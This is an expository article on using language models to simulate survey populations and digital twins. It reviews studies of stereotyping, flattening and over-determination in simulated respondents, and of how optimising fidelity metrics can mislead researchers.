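# Stereotypes and metric gaming in simulations of human populations with language models

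## What simulated populations are and how they can take shortcuts

A simulated population is a set of people played by a language model. To make one, a researcher writes a short description of a person (the persona), adds a survey question, and records the model's reply as that person's answer. The model answering under one persona is a simulated respondent. A thousand personas produce what looks like a poll of a thousand people. Researchers also call a simulated population a silicon sample.

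The practice has spread well beyond universities. Pew Research Center describes companies that ask AI what people would think instead of asking the people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) named ten firms that offered customer research of this kind. By 2025, the market-research association Esomar had issued guidance for buyers.

A shortcut is any way for a simulated population to score well on a test without reproducing the features of people that the test was meant to measure. The two most important kinds are stereotyping and metric gaming. In stereotyping, the model answers as the typical member of a group would. In metric gaming, the people who build the simulation improve a score until it no longer measures how faithful the simulation is.

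### From silicon samples to digital twins

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the backgrounds of real participants in large US surveys, including three waves of the American National Election Studies, into short first-person backstories. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued each backstory, and the team compared its output with the participant's own answers. Many later studies use a simpler demographic persona, which lists only attributes such as age, sex, race, education and party.

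GPT-3 learned from internet text, and internet users are not a fair sample of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues got round this by taking the mix of people from the survey and only the answers from the model. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with each background, and the model supplies P(V | B), the chance of each vote given that background. The estimate is valid only if the model gets P(V | B) right, and most problems with simulated populations start with errors in P(V | B).

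"Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples" defines "algorithmic fidelity" as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. It sets four criteria. First, readers must be unable to tell the generated text from human text. Second, they must be able to infer the persona from the answer. Third, the answer must follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content. Fourth, the answers must show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

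In one study by Argyle and colleagues, 2,873 people judged short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, and they guessed that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In another, simulated votes correlated between 0.90 and 0.94 with reported ones. This is less surprising than it looks. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that a persona that mentions party or earlier attitudes already contains much of the information needed to predict the answer to a political question. A third study gave GPT-3 eleven of a participant's real answers and had it predict the twelfth, which tests whether the model has learned how answers go together but not whether it would produce a realistic set of twelve unaided. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate specific individuals.

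In the same year Park, O’Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters into a small video-game town. Each began as one paragraph giving an occupation and some relationships. What they had that a silicon sample lacks was memory, which worked roughly as follows:

- The software writes everything a character perceives into a running list, the memory stream.
- Before the character acts, the software scores each memory for recency (which decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour since the last retrieval), importance (the language model's own rating from 1 to 10) and relevance (closeness in meaning to the current situation). It rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and passes the top memories to the model.
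- When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the model draws broader conclusions from them and stores those as memories too.
- The model also writes plans, which go into the same list and can change as events unfold.

Park and colleagues gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Invitations spread through the town over two days, and five characters turned up at the right time. The team also ran ablations, rerunning the system with a part removed to see what that part contributed, and found that the memory of observations, the broader conclusions and the plans each mattered. They measured believability, which is different from how accurately the characters represented any real town. Researchers still use the term "generative agent" for a language model with a description of a person, and often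 a memory, that can answer or act as that person over time.

Researchers were simulating societies long before language models existed. In a classical agent-based model, the researcher writes the rules by hand. For example, an agent might move house when fewer than a third of its neighbours resemble it, and the researcher observes the combined effect of thousands of such moves. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief, describes the trade-off. Hand-written rules make results fairly easy to interpret, but they limit the situations an agent can handle and oversimplify people. A language model can respond to almost any situation that someone can describe, but it has no written rules that a researcher could read to find out why the simulated people behaved as they did. Researchers therefore have to judge the simulation almost entirely by comparing it with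 human data.

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes how researchers then shifted their attention from populations to identifiable people. A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from detailed data on one real person and compare with that same person. To collect such data, Toubia and colleagues asked each of over 2,000 people more than 500 questions. The Stanford brief describes agents based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans.

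### Six claims, from toplines to interaction

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what it's for. Suppose a city is thinking of charging drivers to enter the centre, and simulates its residents before deciding. It might want any of the following, listed roughly from easy to hard.

| Claim | What the city wants to know | Human data that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Toplines | What share of residents support the charge? | Answer shares from a survey |
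| Subgroup differences | How far apart are drivers and cyclists? | A survey with enough people in each group |
| Individual answers | Does this particular resident support it? | That resident's own answers, ideally given twice |
| Joint structure | Do supporters of the charge also want more bus lanes? | Several answers from each person |
| Effects of an intervention | Would a leaflet about air quality raise support? | A randomised experiment |
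| Outcomes of interaction | What happens to support once residents argue about it? | Records of real groups over time |

A topline is the share of a population that gives each answer to one question (statisticians call it the marginal distribution). Joint structure is how people's answers to one question are related to their answers to others.

Hou and Wang use a similar list of six levels, but theirs has no level for interaction, and its last level is whether confidence intervals can be trusted. Of the 27 studies they found with a proper human comparison, 23 covered toplines and 19 covered subgroup differences, but only six covered individual answers and five covered joint structure. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the two easiest claims, and success on those does not carry over to the rest.

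A simulation can get the overall figure, or topline, right while getting the subgroups wrong. In one of Hou and Wang's examples, two groups are the same size, and 30% of one and 70% of the other say yes. A simulation that puts both at 50% matches the topline but misses the 40-point difference between the groups. Errors can also cancel out. If a simulation puts the groups at 40% and 80%, too high in both, and also wrongly makes the first group 70% of the population, the topline is 52%, close to the true 50%. Correcting only the population mix would make the estimate worse, moving it to 60%, because the two errors had happened to offset each other.

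People do not always give the same answers when asked the same questions twice. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a respondent, human or simulated, repeats their answers. To account for this, researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is the share of a person's answers that an agent gets right divided by the share that the person repeats later. An agent that gets 60% right for someone who repeats 80% of their answers has a normalised accuracy of 75%.

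Making a simulation more accurate about individuals can make its topline less accurate. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a simulation in which everyone says yes is right about 70% of them, but its topline is 100% instead of 70%. A simulation that draws each answer at random, with a 70% chance of yes, gets the topline right but is right about only 58% of individuals (0.7² + 0.3²). So the order in the table is only a rough guide to difficulty.

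An intervention effect is a difference between two conditions, so a simulation's errors cancel out only if they are the same size in both. A good match to ordinary survey answers is therefore little evidence about whether the simulation estimates the effect accurately. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that people often fail to do what they say they intend, so matching their survey answers also cannot establish that a simulation predicts their actions.

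When agents interact, each agent's output becomes another's input, and small errors can compound. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that limited variety among the agents restricts what these simulations can be good for. That seems right for the city's debate about the charge, since there may be nobody to hold out against the majority if the simulated residents are too alike.

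### Answering as the stereotype

There is good reason to doubt the usual assumption that each call to the model is one random draw from the people who fit the persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that could correctly state that answers should split 70 to 30, but gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked for one answer at a time.

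Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, propose that the model behaves more like a judge working from a few cues than like a sampled respondent. Real people with the same profile differ from one another, but the model repeatedly gives the answer characteristic of the profile. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona fixes the simulated answer more strongly than the same attributes fix a real person's. It explains why simulations so often succeed for groups and fail for individuals. Group averages depend mostly on the part of an answer that the profile predicts, and the simulation lacks the part that varies among people with the same profile.

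The visible result is flattening, in which the simulated members of a group are more alike than the real ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a stereotype as flattening combined with bias, which is a systematic error about a particular group. The paper also cautions that avoiding stereotypes can make a simulation less accurate. About 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024, so a model that simulates equal numbers of men and women misrepresents that population.

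In Pew's own tests, too, simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to show some answers as nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Republicans and Black adults were among the groups that digital twins got most wrong (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). But models can also understate group differences. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), models generally overstated age differences on two outcomes, but on a third all four models made the age groups too similar.

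Stereotyping is a shortcut because it often scores well on tests that count correct guesses. If you know only a stranger's profile, your best single guess is the most common answer among people with that profile.

### Raising the score

Metric gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most studies of simulated populations describe the problem without mentioning Goodhart.

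El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both versions and express the idea in a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a simulation, G would be its fidelity and M its benchmark score. M and G may correlate well across all the options, but a builder keeps the options with the highest M. Among those, the correlation falls to about zero under the weak form of the law, so further effort on the score is wasted, while under the strong form it turns negative and further effort does harm.

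Which form applies depends on how often the discrepancy ξ is very large. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the law has very little effect. If extreme discrepancies are common, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal may be safe only for picking out roughly the better half of the options. A builder who keeps the best of fifty prompts is picking the top 2%. Nobody knows how ξ is distributed for simulated populations, so the model is a reason to worry about heavy selection, but it can't be used to estimate the damage.

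At least one study demonstrates this directly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment covering 62 countries. They compared prompts by how close each simulated answer came to the real one, using only people who had received no intervention, as a builder would have to do before knowing the true effects. The prompt that came closest with all three models included real answers from six similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For one model's predictions of a tree-planting task, the average error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Another prompt, which did not consistently come closest, improved the estimates in 8 of 9 combinations. Larger gains in realism tended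 to go with larger losses in accuracy about effects (a rank correlation of −0.52), which looks like the strong form of the law. The study tested only small models and one topic, so the size of these losses may not carry over to other simulations.

This can happen without anyone cheating. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ordinary ways in which AI benchmarks lose their meaning: models train on the test items, developers report selectively, and developers tune their systems to please the raters. The first two have close counterparts in simulated populations. Models may have trained on old polls, which are on the internet, and a team can easily publish only the questions on which its simulation did well.

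Simulated answers can also be calibrated, which means adjusting them so that their toplines, overall or by group, match human figures. The adjusted figures may be useful, but the match is no longer evidence of anything, because the adjustment guarantees it. Rectification instead uses a small human sample to estimate the error in a large simulated one, then removes that error from a particular estimate. As Hou and Wang note, such a correction can improve an average without changing any simulated record, so the simulated people remain as stereotyped as before.

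### A hundred people and two questions

A small example shows how little a topline can reveal. Take 100 people, half in each of two parties, who answer yes or no to two questions. On each question exactly 50 say yes. All three of these populations fit that description:

| Population | Yes to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
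| Humans | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Stereotyped (everyone follows the party line) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Random answers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The correlation is the difference between the share who say yes to both and the share expected if the answers were unrelated (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), divided by the variance of each answer (also 0.25). For the humans, it is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.2.

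The differences are large when the answers are used together. Among the humans, someone who says yes to the first question has a 60% chance of saying yes to the second. The chance is 100% in the stereotyped population and 50% among the random answers. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how strongly a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. A campaign that wanted to know how many people would back both proposals would get 30 from the humans, 50 from the stereotyped population and 25 from the random answers.

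Breaking the toplines down by party catches the stereotyped and random populations, but it can miss others. Suppose 30 of the 50 humans in one party say yes to each question, and 20 of the 50 in the other. The stereotyped population shows 50 and 0, and the random one 25 and 25, so both fail the check. In a fourth population, the model has the correct chance of a yes for each party (60% and 40%) and draws every answer separately. On average, this population passes the check for both parties on both questions, but its answers split 26/24/24/26, and the correlation is 0.04, a fifth of the human figure.

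According to Hou and Wang, two answers are associated partly because groups differ and partly because the answers are linked among people in the same group. Drawing each answer separately keeps the differences between groups but removes the links within them. In this example, the links within parties made up four fifths of the total association.

Errors in both directions occur in practice. Anthis and colleagues cite work in which personality traits were much more strongly correlated in models than in people. Hou and Wang cite a test on US census questions in which many models' answers moved closer to an even spread across the options when the researchers shuffled their order.

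## Measuring how far the persona dictates the answer

If personas dictate answers too strongly, a person's attributes should predict the simulated answers better than they predict that person's real ones. Testing this requires pairs of human and simulated respondents with identical attributes. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 such pairs from the European Social Survey, which draws random samples of each country's population. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries and asked two low-cost models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 15 of the survey's attitude questions.

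### Five steps

Anyone who has survey records on individuals can repeat the procedure:

1. Match each simulated respondent to a real person, writing the persona from that person's own recorded answers. Suchecki and Florès used 31 attributes: country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Leave the questions you want to simulate out of the persona, and ask each one in a separate call, so that the model cannot read its earlier answers.
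2. Predict the human answers from the attributes with a regression, then predict the simulated answers from the same attributes in the same way. Score each regression on people you left out when fitting it. The score, R², is the share of the variance in the answers that the attributes account for.
3. Put the results on one scale. Explained variance = R² × variance of the simulated answers / variance of the human answers. Without this step, a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can look very predictable just because there is so little to predict.
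4. Ask again, with identical prompts, and measure how much the answers change from call to call.
5. Mask the attributes that matter most for each question, collect new answers, and see which attributes predict them now.

The first three steps gave these results. Apart from the last row, each figure is an average over the 15 questions.

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
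| Variance of the answers (humans = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective dimensions (at most 15) | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The persona explains 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in the humans', and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The "typical answer" is what the regression fitted to human data predicts for someone with that profile. Both models follow it more closely than real people do, but they poorly predict the answers of the particular person behind the persona. A researcher who already has human answers to fit the regression on would predict individuals more accurately with it than with either language model, since its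 predictions correlate 0.44 with individuals' answers.

The models followed the typical answer only in that their answers put people in roughly the right order. The models' average answers were off by about half a human standard deviation (0.44 for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini), mostly towards more interest in politics, more concern about climate change and less deference to authority. Before Suchecki and Florès removed these shifts, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than real people's were.

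The number of effective dimensions measures how many independent patterns are needed to describe a population's 15 answers. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁ to λ₁₅ are the eigenvalues of the answers' correlation matrix. It is 15 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they all move together. The drop to about five means that simulated attitudes are too tightly correlated, a problem that needs separate tests.

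Over-determination is also different from a lack of variety. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona alone produced 1.22 times the entire human variance in both models, while in the humans it explained 0.228 of the variance. Answers about interest in politics varied little in the models. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, against 33% of the humans, so there was hardly any variance for the persona to explain.

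Some of the gap with GPT-5-mini could come from noise in human answers, which no set of attributes could predict. Suchecki and Florès calculated that for noise to explain the whole gap on the median question, test-retest reliability would have to be as low as 0.22, much lower than survey researchers usually assume. At that level, more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers would be noise.

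I think a different objection matters more, at least for Gemini. A simulated respondent is defined only by its persona, so its answers can vary only with the persona and the randomness of sampling. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely output each time. This removes nearly all of the randomness, so some of Gemini's predictability must come from the setting. GPT-5-mini is the fairer test because it ran at its default temperature of 1, and the persona left even less of the variance in its answers unexplained.

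### Asking again and hiding cues

For the fourth step, Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of the personas three times each. Two answers to the same prompt were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between calls was 0.098 on the human scale, or 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained in real people.

Two people with the same profile differ partly because of lasting things the profile omits, such as a bad experience with a landlord or a religious upbringing, and these can affect many of their answers from one year to the next. More randomness between calls would not reproduce these differences, because it starts afresh with every question. It would spread the answers out without giving any simulated respondent a consistent character. Averaging over repeated calls doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's usual answer for that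 persona.

To choose what to mask, the team estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictable part of the answers. They used Shapley values, which average an attribute's contribution over the different orders of adding the attributes to a regression. In humans, country accounted for 32% of the predictable part and personal values for 37%. In GPT-5-mini, country accounted for 9% and personal values for 70%. The model relied most on the personal value closest in meaning to the question. For support for reducing income differences, the persona's rating of equal treatment made up 14% of the predictable part in humans, 48% in Gemini and 67% in GPT-5-mini. The personal values always came last in the persona, immediately before the question, so their position may explain some of the models' reliance on them.

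Then, for each question, the team hid the three attributes that mattered most to GPT-5-mini. They deleted the attributes' lines in one condition and replaced their values with "not recorded" in another, in case shortening the prompt itself affected the answers. The variance that the persona explained fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with "not recorded". More than half the answers changed, compared with about 30% between identical calls.

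The other 28 attributes explained 0.184 of the variance with the full persona and 0.230 after the top three were removed. This is the best evidence that the model moves to other cues. Suchecki and Florès also report an earlier run in which they removed only the leading attribute, and the second-ranked one took the lead on 13 of 15 questions. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing the top item from any ranking tends to move the next one up.

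Two features of the set-up probably contribute to the model's switching between cues, though Suchecki and Florès observed only its answers and make no claim about its internal workings. First, the attributes overlap in meaning, so a persona that rates helping others highly still suggests an answer about inequality after the line on equal treatment is removed. Second, the prompt requires exactly one of the listed options and doesn't offer "don't know", so the model has to base an answer on whatever attributes remain.

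The model doesn't always switch successfully to the remaining cues. After the team deleted income, health and main activity, the persona explained only a tenth as much variance in life satisfaction as before, and the share of personas getting the most common answer rose from 42% to 70%. But for the question about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, openness to new experiences became the leading cue, and the masked persona explained more variance than the complete one. On average, answers became more concentrated after masking. Builders therefore can't expect to detect gaps in their personas from the answers.

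The repeat and masking experiments used only GPT-5-mini. All prompts were in English and described the persona as a "consumer" even when the question was about politics. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, although the results give little support for selling them as stand-ins for individuals.

### Insiders, outsiders and caricatures

Explained variance measures how tightly the persona controls the answer, not whether the answer resembles anything that members of the group would say. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests this resemblance using free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered about the group or as if they belonged to it. Four models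 from 2023, including GPT-4, each wrote 100 answers per identity.

The researchers compared the models' answers with how members of a group describe themselves and how outsiders imagine that group. They call it misportrayal when a model's answers are closer to the outsiders'. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person.

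On two political questions per identity (48 comparisons), the count was 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for Generation Z and a person with impaired vision, and 26 for a woman, but 15 for a White person. The content could be crude, as when GPT-4, asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, wrote about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. On tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, the researchers found no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

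In many cases the insiders' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly from each other, so a model counted as closer to outsiders may be only slightly closer. Some participants also seem to have used a language model to write their replies. One of the researchers judged that a model had written eight of the 100 outsiders' replies about being a woman and none of the women's own. For replies about being non-binary, the figures were six and two. Two of the six measures depend on the single closest human reply, so even a few machine-written replies could have made the models appear closer to the outsiders.

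The evidence for flattening is more consistent. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than the humans by nearly every measure of diversity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When they raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, its words became as varied as the humans', but only because the text had become nonsense, and its meanings were still less varied.

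An earlier measure looked for caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define it as exaggerating what is distinctive about a persona at the expense of a real response to the topic. Their test compares three sets of text from one model, usually 100 outputs each:

- the persona discussing the topic, say a non-binary person on computers and electronics;
- an unspecified "person" discussing the same topic;
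- the persona with no topic at all.

They first train a classifier to tell the persona's text from the unspecified person's. If it can't, the simulation is not a caricature, because the persona has made no detectable difference. If it can, they look for words that distinguish the text with no topic from the text with no persona, and use them to draw a line in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. Let c be a set of texts' average similarity to the persona's end of that line. The exaggeration score is then

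(c(persona and topic) − c(topic only)) / (c(persona only) − c(topic only)).

The score runs from 0, where the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, to 1, where it answers as if no topic had been given. When asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4's non-binary persona wrote mostly about identity. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

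The measure needs no human data and is quick to run. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many agents, reran it on GPT-3.5 with 15 personas in about 20 minutes. But the measure compares a model only with itself, so a high score is a reason to check what real members of the group say, not proof that they would say something else. Human readers' judgment isn't a safe substitute for that check because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of.

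Newer models still produce stereotyped text. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same six questions while posing as people with matching demographics. Words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" distinguished the models' minority personas, while the human participants in every group wrote mostly about people, work and daily life. The stereotypes were often flattering, so a filter for hostile language would have missed them. Text from simulated Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 on a positivity scale, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants.

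Race still dominated the text when the prompts also included age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The comparison isn't quite even, since the prompts specified the persona's race and the survey did not mention the participants' race. But most people build personas this way, and the result fits with over-determination, in which a model uses an attribute in the prompt whether or not it is relevant to the question.

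Models can also use stereotypes to infer a person's group from their personality traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the people who had filled them in. GPT-4o made about 30% of these people LGBTQ+. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a scale associated with coldness and disregard for convention, the share rose to 94%. GPT-3.5 stayed below 1% throughout, so not every model shows this stereotype.

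### Who is harmed

If the city from the congestion-charge example asks simulated blind residents what they need from a redesigned street, it may get sighted people's ideas about blindness presented as blind people's own. Wang and colleagues connect this to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. For instance, autistic people who wanted accommodation and less stigma saw priority given to the medical treatment that relatives and carers favoured.

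Flattening most harms people whose experience differs from the rest of their group's. Wang and colleagues give the example of Black women, whose circumstances are lost if every simulated woman answers as women typically do. Their models also wrote repeatedly about non-binary people having their pronouns ignored, as though all of them used "they". A human participant, however, explained that he used both "he" and "they". In GPT-4o's invented populations, the harm would come from associating being LGBTQ+ with having a disordered personality.

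Such errors are also least likely to be noticed when they concern small groups. If a simulation is wrong by 30 percentage points about a group that makes up 2% of the population, the estimate for the whole population shifts by only 0.6 points.

Language models also misportray majority groups, as the result for White personas shows. The argument about harm rests on history and on who already has other ways of being heard. None of these experiments followed a real decision to see whom the simulated answers hurt, so the size of the harm is unknown.

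### What causes the stereotypes

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so when a text mentions a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model prompted with "a blind person" then imitates texts about blind people. This would explain why White personas did so badly, since White Americans rarely comment on being White.

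The explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because testing it would require training a model on text labelled with its writers' identities. An experiment with names gives it some indirect support. Names appear beside what people write more often than group labels do, and when the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. The change was less consistent for White names.

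Another proposed cause is that the model gives the most likely answer instead of sampling from all the plausible ones. This alone would be enough to produce over-determination. In the earlier example of a hundred people, 60% of one party and 40% of the other said yes, so party explained only 4% of the variance. If a model with exactly correct estimates for both parties always gave each party's more likely answer, one party would always say yes and the other would always say no, and party would explain all of the variance. The model that could describe a split in opinion but not reproduce it behaved this way.

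The cause of this habit is less clear. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which they describe as rewarding the more likely output. I doubt this is the main reason. A model minimises cross-entropy by matching the frequencies in its training text, so a perfectly trained model, sampled at temperature 1, would reproduce the variety of opinions in that text, even if they were not the opinions of the people being simulated.

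*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a cause. It compares three base models, trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models, further trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each model answered 59 of Pew's economics questions in free text, as a member of the general public or of one of six groups such as Republicans or Protestants. A separate language model then sorted the replies into the survey's answer options.

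The base models came closer than the post-trained models to the human distributions in all 21 combinations of model pair and population. Differences between groups were about 0.7 times the human size with the base models and about twice the human size with the post-trained models. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording, even though the researchers ran these models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

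This makes post-training the best-supported cause of exaggerated group differences and repetitive answers. The test wasn't perfectly controlled, because base models can't follow instructions and needed a different prompt, laid out as an interview. It also covered only one survey and models of at most 32 billion parameters. But when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked directly for a group's percentages, the post-trained versions of the two larger models were more accurate than the base versions.

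It is still unclear whether preference training in particular causes over-determination. Post-training has several stages, and Grief-Albert and colleagues did not separate them. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced the variety of a model's output more than training on example answers did, but they say their own study cannot attribute over-determination to preference training. Removing moralising replies from the fine-tuning data is not enough to prevent a model from flattening groups, since one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested had been trained without such replies and still did so.

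Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model always plays a helpful assistant, so that a simulated Republican is an assistant's impression of a Republican. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes all output less random. Distinguishing the two explanations would require examining the models' internal representations and testing the models after each stage of training. Outsiders cannot even compare the base and post-trained versions of the most capable models, because the companies that make them do not release the base versions.

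## Choosing what to tell the model about each person

If a model gives stereotyped answers when it is told little about a person, the natural remedy is to tell it more. Some information is much easier to get than the rest. Demographics take almost no effort to collect when a census or an earlier survey already records them. A short self-description takes a participant a few minutes. A model can invent backstories for any number of people, but there are then no real people to compare them with. Questionnaires about personality and identity, answers to earlier surveys, and long interviews all take up people's time and create private records that someone has to protect.

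The expensive material usually helps, but less than you would expect from the headline figures, and mainly when it is relevant to the questions the simulation has to answer.

### Five versions of the same 1,052 people

In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared most of these options on the same people. A recruitment firm found 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. In the summer of 2024, each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked 99 questions from the script of the American Voices Project, an earlier study of Americans' lives, and improvised another 82 on average. The script starts with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money, politics, race and religion. The researchers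 used an existing script so that they could not shape the interview to suit their tests, even unintentionally.

Participants then answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

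To simulate a person, the team put the chosen material into the prompt with up to four questions, and the model picked answers from the listed options. A persona made of survey answers never included the answers the model had to predict. For a personality question, the team also removed every other question about the same trait from the persona.

These are the latest results, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

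| Material in the persona | What the participant supplied | Answers predicted exactly | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Self-description | One paragraph | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | The rest of the two questionnaires | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | Two hours of conversation | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Survey answers and interview | Both of these | 72.8% | 0.92 |
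| The participants, two weeks later | – | 79.5% | 1 |

The self-descriptions did no better than five demographic facts. One participant, asked to describe themselves as if to a stranger, wrote about family, sport, travel and restaurants, which helps little in predicting views on the courts or welfare spending.

Interviews and surveys tied, whereas interviews had clearly beaten surveys in the first version of the study, in 2024. In that version, interview agents predicted 68.85% of participants' answers exactly, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalised accuracy of 0.85 that made the study well known. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33.

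The team then checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates, and dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had practically asked already, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. After this revision, still with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the normalised figures were 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both and 74% for demographics. The duplicates had inflated the interview figure. With Claude Opus 5.5, putting them back raises interview accuracy by about three points.

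Survey answers also take less time to collect. Participants spent a median of 55 minutes on the questionnaires, games and experiments together, less than half the length of the interview. They received $60 for the first round, including the interview, and $30 for the second. At those rates, payments to the 1,458 people whom the firm counted as finishing the first round and the 1,052 who finished both total about $119,000, before bonuses and recruitment costs.

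### How much of the score is about the person

Most of a normalised accuracy of 0.92 can be reached without knowing anything about the individual. Park and colleagues separately examined 132 questions that also appeared in recent national rounds of the General Social Survey. Predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant was right 57.2% of the time. Demographic personas, which gave the model five facts about each person, were right 58.6% of the time, an improvement of 1.4 percentage points. Combining survey answers with the interview raised accuracy to 71.8%, and the participants themselves reached 78.8%.

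A fairer summary is how much each kind of material closes the gap between the score from demographics and the participants' own consistency. On the 150 questions, that gap is 19.1 points. The interview closes 47% of it, and the interview with survey answers closes 65%. These are real improvements in knowledge of individuals, but both figures are well below 92%.

The retest isn't a true ceiling either, because an agent can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question on any given day. They will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). In the GPT-4o analysis, normalised accuracy reached 1.05 on whether participants had a supervisor at work. A score near 1 therefore doesn't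 show that the agent captures nearly everything about the person.

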